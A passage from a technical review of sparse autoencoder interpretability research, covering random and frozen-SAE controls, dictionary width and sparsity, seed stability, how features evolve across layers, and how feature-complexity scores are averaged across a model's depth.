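Another kind of control keeps the trained language model but makes part of the SAE random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tried three versions. The *frozen encoder* has random encoder weights, which largely determine when each feature is active. The *frozen decoder* has random feature directions. The *soft-frozen decoder* can adjust its feature directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

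These are the results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 160 active features per token:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The probing test measures how well the best single feature predicts a concept, such as a review's sentiment. The editing test checks whether changing some features can alter one fact and leave others intact, for example by making the model say that Paris is in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 on automated interpretability, and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90.

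Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs. Their headline figures use the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline did well on every test. When they repeated the experiments with three random seeds at three combinations of model and layer, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

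The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a component of length 0.6 in any perpendicular direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Training can use that component and can change the encoder freely.

The frozen encoder is the most relevant baseline for complexity, because the complexity measures concern a feature's input side, which the encoder determines. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features had interpretability scores above 0.7, so learning seems to matter for the input side. The study doesn't measure complexity, but the same baseline could help explain why complexity rises with depth. If random encoder weights produced the same rise in token entropy across the layers, the rise would be a property of the layers' activity as a whole rather than of the particular features that SAEs learn.

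### Width and sparsity

Widening an SAE can lower one measure of complexity or raise another, depending on which feature splits. Suppose a narrow dictionary has one feature that fires equally on eight colour words. Its token entropy is 3 bits, and its semantic regex is `[:field color:]`. If a wider dictionary splits this into eight features, one for each word, the average token entropy falls to 0 bits. The component count stays at 1, but the component is now a symbol instead of a field. If the wider dictionary instead splits a detector for the letter P by context, the token entropy stays at 0 and the component count rises, because each description must include a context.

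Using the same width at every layer doesn't solve this. If a later layer represents twice as many things as an early one, a dictionary of 16,000 features will be coarser at the later layer, and its features may be broader for that reason alone. Boggust and colleagues found rising component counts in Gemma with both 16,000 and 65,000 features per layer, so their result is less likely to depend on a particular width.

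A fixed number of active features can cause a similar problem. If each vector in an early layer has 16 ingredients and each vector in a later layer has 32, an SAE with 16 active features per token can give every ingredient in the early layer its own feature. In the later layer, it has to leave some out or combine them. If it combines them in pairs, and the two ingredients in each pair activate equally strongly but on different words, each feature's token entropy goes up by 1 bit even though the ingredients are no more complex.

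This may have affected the clinical result. Sainsbury and colleagues used 16 active features per token at every layer. On the outpatient records, the SAEs explained essentially all of the variance at layer 0, 84.8% at layer 6 and 86.0% at layer 9. (On the intensive-care records, they explained 89.5% at layer 6 and 88.4% at layer 9, so the late recovery that the study describes for both datasets appears only in the outpatient records.) The broadest features in the comparison, those at layer 6, came from an SAE that fitted its layer much less well than the one at layer 0. When the researchers varied the settings at layer 6, the number of active features had a large effect on the variance explained. Measuring token types per feature at each setting would show whether the broadening also depends on the number of active features.

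A random-network control can't fully rule out this explanation. Training may give later layers more ingredients per vector, and a fixed limit would then produce broader features in the trained model but not in the random one. The rise would have a learned cause, but the SAE would have made a denser layer appear to have more complex features.

The amount of SAE training can also affect layers unequally. Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, using either 1 million or 1 billion tokens. The SAEs trained on 1 million tokens had slightly lower interpretability scores in the earliest layers, and their scores declined sharply in later layers.

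An SAE may also miss most of a layer's features while reconstructing its activity fairly well. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with artificial data built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three of the four types of SAE found only 7% to 9% of the features, although they explained about 71% of the variance. The fourth found 43%. Almost all the features the SAEs found were common ones. A comparison of a real model's layers could therefore miss rare but complex features, and might miss more of them in some layers than in others.

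### Features that depend on the random seed

Two SAEs that start from different random weights can learn different features from the same layer. To study this, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 with the same data in the same order (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026). For each feature in one SAE, they measured the reappearance rate, which is the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that have a feature with a similar direction (a cosine of at least 0.7). They call a feature *stable* if its rate is at least 0.95 and *unstable* if it is at most 0.05.

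Unstable features often detect spelling, such as words that begin with "wr" or contain "cran". Some stable features respond to single words, but others respond to expressions like "no longer", words related to peace, or phrases that refer back to something mentioned earlier. Among features with reasonably accurate descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of descriptions of unstable features and 11.3% of descriptions of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% for unstable features and 32.0% for stable ones. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from their descriptions alone.

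The share of unstable features varies with depth, which could affect a comparison between layers:

| Model | Layer | Unstable, with 16,384 features | Unstable, with 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4 | 21.9% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2 | 7 | 8.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 3.1% | 4.0% |
| Pythia-160M | 4 | 13.6% | 4.9% |
| Pythia-160M | 7 | 6.2% | 46.8% |
| Pythia-160M | 10 | 6.4% | 11.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 7 | 4.2% | 2.1% |
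| Gemma-2-2B | 12 | 1.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 18 | 0.5% | 2.0% |

Suppose that in GPT-2, every unstable feature has one component in its description and every other feature has two. With the narrower dictionaries, the average would be 0.219 × 1 + 0.781 × 2 = 1.78 at layer 4 and 0.031 × 1 + 0.969 × 2 = 1.97 at layer 10. The average would rise by about 11% only because a smaller share of the later layer's features is unstable. With the wider dictionaries, it would rise by less than 3%. These component counts are invented, but the calculation shows that a modest rise could come from a change in the mix of stable and unstable features, and that the size of the rise could depend on dictionary width.

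Measuring only stable features would avoid this but lose some information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different SAEs occupy much the same region of the space of possible activity, even though their directions differ. Different pairs of axes can describe the same flat map in the same way. The region is real, but the complexity of any one unstable feature may depend on which axes the SAE happened to learn. Unstable features also matter less individually. Removing them did less damage to the SAE's reconstruction and the model's next-word predictions than removing a quarter as many stable features.

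In the same study, Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2 as a control. The share of stable features fell sharply, but many descriptions still had high detection scores. Checking whether features reappear across seeds can therefore help distinguish learned features from accidental ones when description scores can't.

In the clinical study, only 21% of features reappeared across three seeds. The difference between layers 0 and 6 may still hold, because averages can be stable even when individual features aren't. But Sainsbury and colleagues advise treating individual features, such as the one for sedation, only as illustrations.

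### What token-by-token training can miss

An ordinary SAE reconstructs each token's vector separately, so its training favors features for the current word over features for the topic of the whole passage. Suppose each vector in a passage has a topic component of size 0.3, which is the same for every token, and a word component of size 1, which varies at random. For any one token, a word feature can reduce the squared error by up to 1, while a topic feature can reduce it by only 0.3² = 0.09. If we average the vectors over 100 tokens, the topic component stays at 0.3, but the word components mostly cancel, leaving about 1/√100 = 0.1. A topic feature can then reduce the squared error by up to 0.09, and word features by only about 0.01.

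Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, trained an SAE on such averages, using conversation turns with the chat model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. In one turn, the assistant claimed that 95 is the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (the correct answer is 88). The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature for incorrect answers to such puzzles. The ordinary SAE's most active features concerned digits and numerical reasoning, not the mistake.

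Der and colleagues picked this example by hand, but they also ran larger tests. A language model judging which list of features described a turn more completely chose the turn-averaged features over the ordinary SAE's strongest features 79.7% of the time. When the judge had to identify the right turn among ten, however, it was 95.0% accurate with the ordinary SAE's features and 73.9% accurate with the turn-averaged ones. Averaging brings out the general character of a passage but loses details that distinguish it from others.

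In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary SAE with one trained on averages over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Both had the same width and were trained on the same text at a single layer of Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The researchers sampled 1,000 features from each SAE and counted a feature as high-level if at least six of ten strong examples shared a concept that no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, could explain. They found that 17.2% of features were high-level in the ordinary SAE and 34.8% in the chunk-trained one. After they removed cue words such as "wait", the ordinary SAE detected less than 5% of the passages in which the model changed its approach while reasoning, and the chunk-trained SAE detected 66%.

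The proportion of high-level features can double without any change in the model or the layer. If later layers hold more information that is spread across a passage, ordinary SAEs will miss more of it in those layers and understate the rise in complexity. But the model doesn't compute an average over a passage for any one token, so the features of an SAE trained on these averages may describe the text better than they describe the model's processing. Neither study compares complexity across layers.

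### Controls for a depth comparison

A convincing comparison would apply the same measure to a trained model and a randomised one at every layer, with SAEs trained in the same way. It would repeat the measurements with several SAE widths and seeds, and report results separately for the features that reappear across these runs. It would also vary the number of active features, so that researchers could compare layers at similar variance explained. Studies that use written descriptions also need several explainers.

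The published results meet these conditions to different degrees:

| Study and measure | Random-network control | Different SAE settings | Different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues, token entropy | Yes, with several kinds of randomisation | Several widths and sparsities, on smaller models | Five, on the smallest model |
| Boggust and colleagues, component count | No | Two widths for Gemma | One dictionary per layer at each width |
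| Lin and colleagues, nonlocality | Curves are for trained models | A whole-vector version needs no SAE | Not needed for the whole-vector version |
| Sainsbury and colleagues, token types per feature | None reported with the layer comparison | Varied at layer 6, to test reconstruction | Three, to test whether features reappear |

Heap and colleagues come closest to answering this question, but their SAEs use the same number of active features at every layer, and their models all belong to one family. For nonlocality, the most valuable addition would be the whole-vector curve for a random network. Component counts need both kinds of control. This would require training new SAEs on a randomised model, but generating the descriptions would take few resources.

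## Do features keep getting more complex up to the last layer?

In Gemma-2-2B, the average number of components in semantic regexes rose across the layers, while mean nonlocality levelled off around the middle. Both figures average over a whole dictionary, which mixes features that a layer has just created with features it inherited. Looking at where a layer's features come from helps show whether later layers keep building more complex ones.

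### Copying, combining and specialising

The simplest source of a feature is the previous layer, because a layer's SAE can learn any direction that is still in the residual stream.

A later feature can also combine earlier ones. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, work this out for *transcoders*, which are close relatives of SAEs. A transcoder learns to imitate an MLP instead of rebuilding a layer's activity, so its features describe what that MLP adds. Suppose an earlier feature j has activation fⱼ and writes along the direction dⱼ, and a later feature i reads along the weights wᵢ. The direct contribution of j to i is

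fⱼ · (dⱼ · wᵢ)

The first factor changes with the text, and the second is a constant that depends only on the trained weights. (A fuller version of the formula also allows for the processing between the two layers.)

Suppose two earlier features, a and b, are each either off (0) or on (1), and a later feature has the activation max(0, 0.6a + 0.6b + c). If c is −1, one active input gives −0.4, which becomes 0, and two give 0.2, so the later feature needs a AND b. If c is −0.5, one active input is enough, so it needs a OR b. The two cases have the same connections and differ only in the constant c.

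A specialised feature is a kind of logical AND of more general features. For example, a feature that fires on "evidence" in any setting could combine with one for legal writing to form a feature for evidence in court.

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, looked for all of these in GPT-2 Small. They ran 10 million tokens through the model and compared every pair of features in adjacent layers, about 6 billion pairs in all, using four measures:

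- *Pearson correlation* is high when two features' activations rise and fall together.
- *Jaccard similarity* is the number of tokens on which both features are active, divided by the number on which at least one is.
- *Necessity* is the share of the later feature's active tokens on which the earlier one is also active.
- *Sufficiency* is the share of the earlier feature's active tokens on which the later one is also active.

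Suppose the earlier feature is active on 100 tokens, the later one on 50, and both on 45. The necessity is 45/50 = 0.90, the sufficiency is 45/100 = 0.45 and the Jaccard similarity is 45/105 = 0.43. Specialisation should produce this combination of high necessity and low sufficiency, since the later feature rarely fires without the earlier one but is inactive on many of the tokens where the earlier one fires.

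Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as passed to the next layer if its Pearson correlation with some feature there was at least 0.95. By this standard, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and this share rose to 80% in the later layers. They suggest that the model may build up features in early layers, use them later, and then drop them.

They also found examples of the other two processes. When a feature for Estonia was active, two features in the previous layer were almost always active too, one for places in the Baltic region and another for place names, especially Estonian ones. A feature for "evidence" in courts, economics and science had a related feature two layers later that specialised in courts.

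Combining features doesn't necessarily produce a more complex one. In one of their OR examples, one earlier feature responds to organisations with "Life" in their names, and the other to terms like MetLife Stadium and Half-Life. The later feature that combines them responds to the word "Life", so its description is shorter than that of either earlier feature.

These relationships are correlations. When the researchers switched off earlier features, the effect on later ones tended to be larger for more similar pairs, but similarity predicted the size of the effect only weakly. The 80% figure also depends on a strict threshold, which an experimenter chose by judging whether pairs of automated descriptions meant the same thing. And a feature may seem new only because the next layer's SAE divided the same activity differently. Balcells and colleagues found no sign that the features that disappeared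 were still present in the part of the next layer's activity that its SAE failed to reconstruct. They suggest that some features may have split or merged. The true share of new content is therefore probably below 80%.

### What copying does to a layer's average

Copied features make a layer's average lag behind the features the layer creates. Suppose the features in layer 0 have one component each, every new feature in a later layer has three, and each layer copies a random half of its dictionary from the layer before:

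| Layer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components per new feature | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Average for the layer | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.75 | 2.88 |

The average rises at every layer, although the features created in layer 4 are no more complex than those created in layer 1. It could keep rising even after new features started getting simpler. If the new features in layer 5 had 2.9 components, the average would still rise slightly, to 2.89.

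How fast the average rises depends on how much each layer copies. If layer 1 had copied only a fifth of its dictionary, its average would already have been 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 2.6. If GPT-2's later layers do copy less, their averages should follow their new features more closely than the early layers' averages do. Boggust and colleagues counted components in GPT-2 dictionaries of the same width as those of Balcells and colleagues, so it should be possible to report copied and new features separately.

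Copied features can also receive different descriptions at different layers. Balcells and colleagues traced a feature for panic from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations of at least 0.96 at every step. GPT-3.5 described it as terms for panic and anxiety in layer 0, instances of the word "panic" in layer 2, and words for urgency or crisis in layer 4. As semantic regexes, the first and third descriptions would be fields and the second would be a symbol. Part of any trend in the kinds of components across layers could therefore come from the explainer rather than from changes in the features.

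### The case for a peak in the middle

A steady rise in complexity would be surprising if the last layers have a different job from the middle ones. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed such a division of labour in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones while models were running. Changes to the first and last layers did the most damage, and models coped well without individual middle layers. From this and other evidence, they proposed four stages of inference:

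1. *Detokenization* combines word fragments and local context into higher-level representations.
2. *Feature engineering* refines features for the entities and the task at hand.
3. *Prediction ensembling* gathers these into plausible next tokens.
4. *Residual sharpening* suppresses features that are irrelevant to the final prediction.

The stages are a hypothesis, and their boundaries are gradual. But if the hypothesis is roughly right, the features that carry the most information about the text should be in the middle of the model, and features near the end should be more involved in choosing the next word.

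Middle layers also tend to give the most useful representations of a text. In *Layer by Layer* (2025), Skean, Arefin and colleagues took vectors from each layer of several models and used them for 32 tasks such as classifying and grouping texts. Intermediate layers often did better than the last one, possibly because the last layer's vector has to be in a form that the model can turn into next-token probabilities. Jin and colleagues' probes had shown a similar peak on inferential questions. Both methods use the whole vector, so neither measures how complex any single feature is.

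Golimblevskaia and colleagues provide evidence about individual features using *WeightLens*, a method for finding tokens that activate a transcoder feature without searching a corpus. It selects candidates by comparing the feature's weights with the vector of every token in the vocabulary, and adds tokens associated with strongly connected features in earlier layers. It then runs the candidates through the model and keeps only those that activate the feature. If no tokens remain, the feature probably depends on context.

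WeightLens found such tokens for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share was high in the early layers, fell in the middle and partly recovered later. The share in Gemma was lowest at layer 12, where most features depended heavily on context and responded to very specific patterns. By layer 21, many token-based features again linked a word to its likely continuation, such as "apologize" to "for". GPT-2 had no dip in the middle. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how the newer models encode word positions.

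The dip fits the idea that features are most complex around the middle, but the transcoders also differ in sparsity. In Gemma, 70 to 88 features are active per token in layers 0 to 7, only 6 in layer 12, and 13 to 41 in layers 18 to 25. A transcoder that uses only six features per token may learn different kinds of features for that reason alone.

A second method, *CircuitLens*, groups the texts that activate a feature by which earlier features and attention heads caused the activation. In Gemma-2-2B, features had an average of 1.05 groups in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7 (a relative depth of 0.28), 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. Several groups can mean that a feature is polysemantic, or that the model has several ways of detecting one concept, so the number of groups isn't a direct measure of abstraction. But the drop after layer 7 does show that the mechanisms that activate features can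 become simpler after the early layers, even if the features' descriptions don't.

### Word-like features return near the output

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) study a feature's input and output using only the weights of the model and its SAEs. For the input, they calculate which tokens' vectors line up with the feature's input weights. For the output, they calculate which next tokens become more likely when the feature adds its direction to the residual stream.

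They call a feature *semantic* if these tokens form a coherent group, meaning that the ten highest-scoring tokens are spelled similarly and have similar vectors, and that the scores are concentrated on a few tokens. A feature that promotes "http", "HTTP" and "https" would be a good example. Most of the literature on depth uses "semantic" to refer to abstract meaning, which is almost the opposite. Here, a high share of semantic features means that many features are closely tied to a particular word.

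In Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, about a quarter of features met this standard on the output side. The share was high in the first layers, fell through the middle and rose again towards the end. Llama-3.1-8B looked different:

| | Early layers | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, either side | High | Low | High |
| Llama-3.1-8B, input side | Very high | Negligible after the first third | Negligible |
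| Llama-3.1-8B, output side | Near zero | Rising | Over 50% at the final layer |

The two kinds of model differ because Gemma uses one table of vectors both to read tokens and to predict them, so a direction that detects "Robert" also looks like one that predicts "Robert". Llama has separate tables, so the two roles can be told apart. Early features are tied to the words the model has read, and late features to the words it is about to produce. These two links probably also explain the two arms of Gemma's U-shape.

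The output-side curves kept much the same shape when Liu and Deng made their thresholds stricter or looser. They also checked the effects directly by removing features while the model was running. In 88% to 100% of pairs, removing a semantic feature changed the score of its top token more than removing another feature of similar strength from the same layer did.

Features in the middle layers were more involved in attention. An attention head weights earlier tokens by comparing a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each earlier one. Liu and Deng calculated how much each feature would affect the queries and keys in the next layer. In both Gemma models, the total was low in the early and late layers and high in the middle. In Llama, the values were nearly all negative, but their size also peaked in the middle.

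They then selected features whose queries concentrated on a few targets, removed them, and measured the change in attention. The median effect was 43 to 2,161 times that of removing a matched feature. Such a feature can have an important function without representing a concept people would recognise. An explainer built on the assumption that every feature has a meaning will still describe it as if it had one.

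### Why input-side descriptions can misjudge late features

Semantic regexes, nonlocality and token entropy all describe what activates a feature, so they may be misleading for late-layer features whose main role is to make a word more likely.

Golimblevskaia and colleagues give the example of a feature in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B that fires on words like "on" and on certain verbs, as in "is proposed" or "were identified". It would be hard to guess what these triggers have in common by looking at them alone. But the feature's main effect is to produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on", which explains why it fires in all of these places.

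Such a feature would take several components to describe by its inputs but only one or two by its outputs. The same should be true of many features that promote a particular word, because that word can follow many different contexts. So features in the later layers could be getting simpler in function even though their component counts rise. Researchers could check this by writing semantic regexes for the tokens that each feature promotes and plotting the input and output component counts by layer.

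What a feature responds to often differs from what it promotes. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent called DAFI that describes each side of a feature and tests the two descriptions separately. They sampled 250 features from five layers of Gemma-2-2B and compared the two sides for the 215 features where both descriptions passed. The two sides expressed the same concept in 29.3% of these features and different but related concepts in 63.7%. For example, one feature responds to tourism and promotes destinations like Malibu and Kauai. In the remaining 7%, the researchers found no connection.

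This mismatch also occurs in early layers. A feature in layer 0 responds to "progress" but promotes British forms such as "whilst". By contrast, a feature in layer 24 responds to construction materials and promotes words for masonry. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that features in early layers rarely contributed directly to the words the model generated next, so the mismatch matters less for them.

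### Layers chosen for their effect on the prediction

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, report a result that seems to reverse the usual order. Their SAE doesn't belong to one layer. For each token, it uses the layer that matters most for the model's next prediction, according to the score

s(ℓ) = g(ℓ) · h(ℓ)

where h(ℓ) is the token's vector at layer ℓ, and g(ℓ) is the gradient of the next token's log probability with respect to that vector. A high score means that setting the vector to zero should greatly reduce this probability.

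They applied this to Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, but only layers 3 to 11 were candidates. They then had GPT-4o sort 100 features into four types, and recorded which layers the strongest activations came from:

| Type of feature | Layers 3–5 | Layers 6–8 | Layers 9–11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word or word family | 55.1% | 10.1% | 34.8% |
| A concept expressed in different words | 74.7% | 1.5% | 23.8% |
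| A pattern of context or discourse | 75.7% | 22.3% | 2.0% |
| Tokens, syntax or noise | 25.5% | 34.4% | 40.1% |

Features for tokens and syntax, which one would expect to be the simplest, came most often from the deepest band, layers 9 to 11, and features for concepts and context came mostly from the shallowest. But the 40.1% share for the deepest band is not far from the baseline, the share the method would give if the type of feature made no difference. Over all tokens, the method chose layer 11 for 17.8% and each layer between 3 and 11 for 8% to 10%, so layers 9 to 11 account for roughly 34% to 38% of all choices. The high shallow shares for concepts and context are further from their baseline.

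They also rest on few features. When GPT-4o classified 100 features in a separate check of its reliability, it put only 6% in the contextual category. If the proportions were similar here, that row of the table covers about six features. Counting many activations per feature doesn't help much, because for 87% of the features, all the activations came from a single layer.

More importantly, the method doesn't identify the layer where a feature arises. All 43 recorded activations of a feature for forms of "act" came from layer 3, while all 64 of a feature for "free" came from layer 11. Both features respond to a single word family, and the word's identity was available before the first layer, so the difference must lie in where that information mattered most for the prediction. Zeng and colleagues make the same distinction and don't present their result as evidence against the usual account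 of what the layers encode. The result also doesn't cover the last four layers, since none of them was a candidate.

### Are later features harder to describe?

If features kept getting more complex, one might expect their descriptions to keep getting worse. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, measured this at five depths of Gemma-2-9B, using a language model that they had trained to describe a feature directly from its vector. The input score tests whether a description captures what activates the feature, and the output score whether it captures the feature's effect on the model's text:

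| Relative depth | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Highest | Highest |
| 50% | Falls | Falls |
| 70% to 90% | Recovers and stays above 80% | Keeps falling, to its lowest value at 90% |

The inputs that activate features were harder to describe at the midpoint than near the end. This agrees with the dip WeightLens found in the middle of Gemma-2-2B and is evidence against the idea that late features have the most obscure triggers.

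The results for output are less clear. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that faithfulness in Gemma-2-2B was low throughout but rose in the later layers, the opposite of the late decline in the output score. Liu, Li and colleagues tested output descriptions at five depths of the same model. DAFI averaged 66.7%, compared with 27.8% for the existing Token Change method, and DAFI's scores varied less across layers.

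These studies use different definitions of success:

- He and colleagues use a test from *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025). The model writes texts while researchers amplify different features, and a judge uses the description to pick out the texts that belong to the right feature.
- Faithfulness, familiar from the tests of semantic regexes, depends on the strength of a feature's effect, so a correct description of a feature with a weak effect gets a low score.
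- DAFI's score concerns the tokens that the feature makes more or less likely. It is the share of the total increase that the description covers, minus a penalty for suppressed tokens that the description wrongly includes.

Suppose a feature raises the scores of various tokens by a total of 10. Tokens that fit its description account for 7 of that, but the description also fits tokens whose scores the feature lowers by a total of 1.5. DAFI's output score is then (7 − 1.5) / 10 = 0.55, just above the pass mark of 0.5.

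Differences between the tests could explain some of the disagreement. Late features have a more direct effect on the output, which should raise faithfulness. But Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that most of this effect falls on the first token generated. DAFI's score would reflect a strong effect on a single token, while a judge reading a longer text might miss it.

The explainers also differ. He and colleagues train theirs to write descriptions that lead to texts on which the feature activates, and the reward doesn't depend on the feature's effects. Their explainer also writes a single description to cover both triggers and effects. If these differ for a late feature, a good description of its triggers may well fail the output test. DAFI avoids this problem by writing two descriptions. The late fall in He and colleagues' output score may therefore be due to a weakness of their explainer,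 so it isn't good evidence that late features have complex effects.

### Unused depth is not the same as simple features

Complexity might also stop rising because the later layers may do relatively little. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, a study of Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) found that layers in the second half of a model changed the residual stream much less than those in the first half. Skipping a layer in the second half also had a much smaller effect on later computation and on the prediction.

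They then looked for signs that models use more layers for harder problems. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model could first find "France" and then use it to find "Paris". A question with more steps might need more layers, because each step depends on the one before. But the researchers found no evidence that models used more layers to combine intermediate results when a question had more steps. This doesn't rule out such composition, since a model could have memorised some of the answers or carried out the steps in a way the tests didn't detect.

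The same study compared shallow and deep models by training linear maps from the layers of one to those of the other. Layers at the same relative depth matched best. Csordás and colleagues conclude that deeper models spread the same kinds of computation over more layers and make finer adjustments at each one. If so, adding layers wouldn't necessarily give a model more complex features, and relative depth is a sensible scale for comparing models of different sizes.

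The features in the later layers may still be complex. If a layer adds nothing, the vectors that leave it are the same as those that entered, so an SAE trained after the layer could find the same features as one trained before it, however complex they are. The complexity curve would be flat there, and skipping the layer would do no harm. A layer can also do something important with simple features, such as making one word much more likely just before the output.

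The small changes in later layers seem to conflict with the finding that 80% of features there appear or disappear from one layer to the next. The two results come from different models, and GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, so each layer may do more of the computation. A small change in the residual stream could also lead the next SAE to divide it into quite different features. Running both measurements on the same model would help decide between these explanations. Transcoders would also help, because they describe only what each MLP adds. If late transcoder features had simple descriptions while SAE features at the same depth had complex ones, the complexity would mostly come from earlier layers.

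## How are thousands of feature descriptions combined into a claim about a model?

A curve of complexity against depth reduces thousands of feature descriptions to one number per layer. To draw it, researchers have to choose which features to describe, how much weight to give each one, and whether to count near-duplicates once or separately. These choices can change the conclusion even if every description is correct.

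### Averages and their margin of error

The simplest method is to describe a random sample of features from each layer and average their scores, as Boggust and colleagues did with 1,000 features per layer. The standard error estimates how much such an average varies from one sample to the next:

standard error = s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation of the scores and n is the number of features. If the component counts in a layer have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error with 1,000 features is 1.5 / √1,000 ≈ 0.047, so a 95% interval extends about 0.09 on either side of the average. For the difference between two such layers, the standard error is √(0.047² + 0.047²) ≈ 0.067, and a gap of more than about 0.13 components is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 features per layer, the number used in the accuracy tests, the margins would be about three times as wide.

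The standard error covers only the error from sampling features. If the explainer adds one unnecessary context to 30% of its descriptions, the average will be 0.3 too high, even if it includes all 16,000 features in the dictionary. This bias cancels out of a comparison between layers only if it is the same in both. The standard error also leaves out differences between dictionaries, because all 1,000 sampled features come from one dictionary with one random seed.

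### Which features should count most?

An ordinary average gives every feature the same weight. Imagine a layer with 900 features that have one component each and fire on 1% of tokens, and 100 features that have six components each and fire on 0.1% of tokens. The ordinary average is (900 × 1 + 100 × 6) / 1,000 = 1.5 components. If we weight each feature by how often it fires, the average becomes

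(900 × 0.01 × 1 + 100 × 0.001 × 6) / (900 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.001) = 9.6 / 9.1 ≈ 1.05

The complex features are a tenth of the dictionary but account for only about 1% of the firing.

Researchers could also weight features by their effect on the output. Suppose a complex feature changes the model's output 20 times as much as a simple one each time it fires. The simple features then have a total weight of 9 and the complex ones 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the average complexity is (9 × 1 + 2 × 6) / 11 ≈ 1.91.

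| Weight | Average components | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.50 | How complex is a feature picked at random from the dictionary? |
| Firing rate | 1.05 | How complex are the features active on a typical token? |
| Firing rate × effect | 1.91 | How complex are the features that influence the output? |

The published component counts are averages that weight every feature equally, regardless of how often it fires. If the complex features in later layers fire rarely, weighting by firing rate could flatten the published rise across layers.

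Weights based on effect are the hardest to obtain, because a feature's effect depends on the task and researchers have to intervene on the model to measure it. A feature's selectivity (how much more strongly it responds to one concept than to others) can be a poor substitute. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) compared the two in GPT-2 Small, using prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Among features that respond to particular names, the more selective ones tended to have less effect on the answer (r = −0.56), so weighting by selectivity would have tended to favor features with less effect. This result comes from one small model on one task.

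### What an average hides

Two layers can have the same average but very different features. If every feature in one layer has two components, the average is 2. If another layer has 800 features with one component and 200 with six, the average is also 2, but only the second layer has any complex features.

A few very long descriptions can also raise an average considerably. Boggust and colleagues (in their discussion of limitations) show that a highly polysemantic feature can get an incoherent description that lists unrelated symbols. Suppose 20 of 1,000 descriptions list 30 symbols each, and the rest have two components. The average is (980 × 2 + 20 × 30) / 1,000 = 2.56, while the median is still 2. Publishing the whole distribution for each layer would show whether a rise in the average comes from most features or from a small minority.

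Proportions of feature types give some of this detail, but they add up to 100%, so one type's share can rise just because another type becomes rarer. For example, the descriptions for an early layer might contain 400 symbols, 400 lexemes and 400 fields, and those for a later layer might contain the same number of symbols and fields but only 100 lexemes. The share of fields would rise from 33% to 44%, although their number stayed the same. This effect can't fully explain the semantic regex results, where the total number of components also rose.

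### Grouping similar features

If a layer has twice as many features for computer code as for law, feature splitting may be the only reason. Grouping similar features before counting them can help, but the result depends on how similarity is defined.

The easiest approach is to group features by their descriptions. But the two "Advertisement" features in Gemma-2-2B have the English descriptions "the word Advertisement" and "advertisement markers", so exact matching would count them separately. Their semantic regexes are identical, but the explainer can also write different regexes for the same sort of feature, such as `[:symbol fruit:]` and `[:symbol fruit:]|[:symbol Fruit:]`. Looser matching would catch these duplicates but would also merge features that differ in ways the descriptions leave out, such as how much of the preceding text they depend on.

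Another approach groups features that are often active together. This can group features that represent different things. In short biographies, for example, a feature for birthplaces and one for dates might be active in nearly all the same passages. The method can also miss duplicates that are rarely active together, such as Zhang and Wang's features for "the" and for possessives, which have a Jaccard similarity of only about 0.02.

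Grouping by direction would put that pair together, but it might also put the "Robert" detector with its neighbours for "once" and for smoking. Linking all neighbours into one group makes this worse. If two features count as neighbours at a cosine of 0.7, an angle of about 45°, then A can be a neighbour of B, and B of C, while A and C are at right angles, and all three would be grouped together. Grouping by direction will also count a concept again at every layer if its direction changes from one layer to the next.

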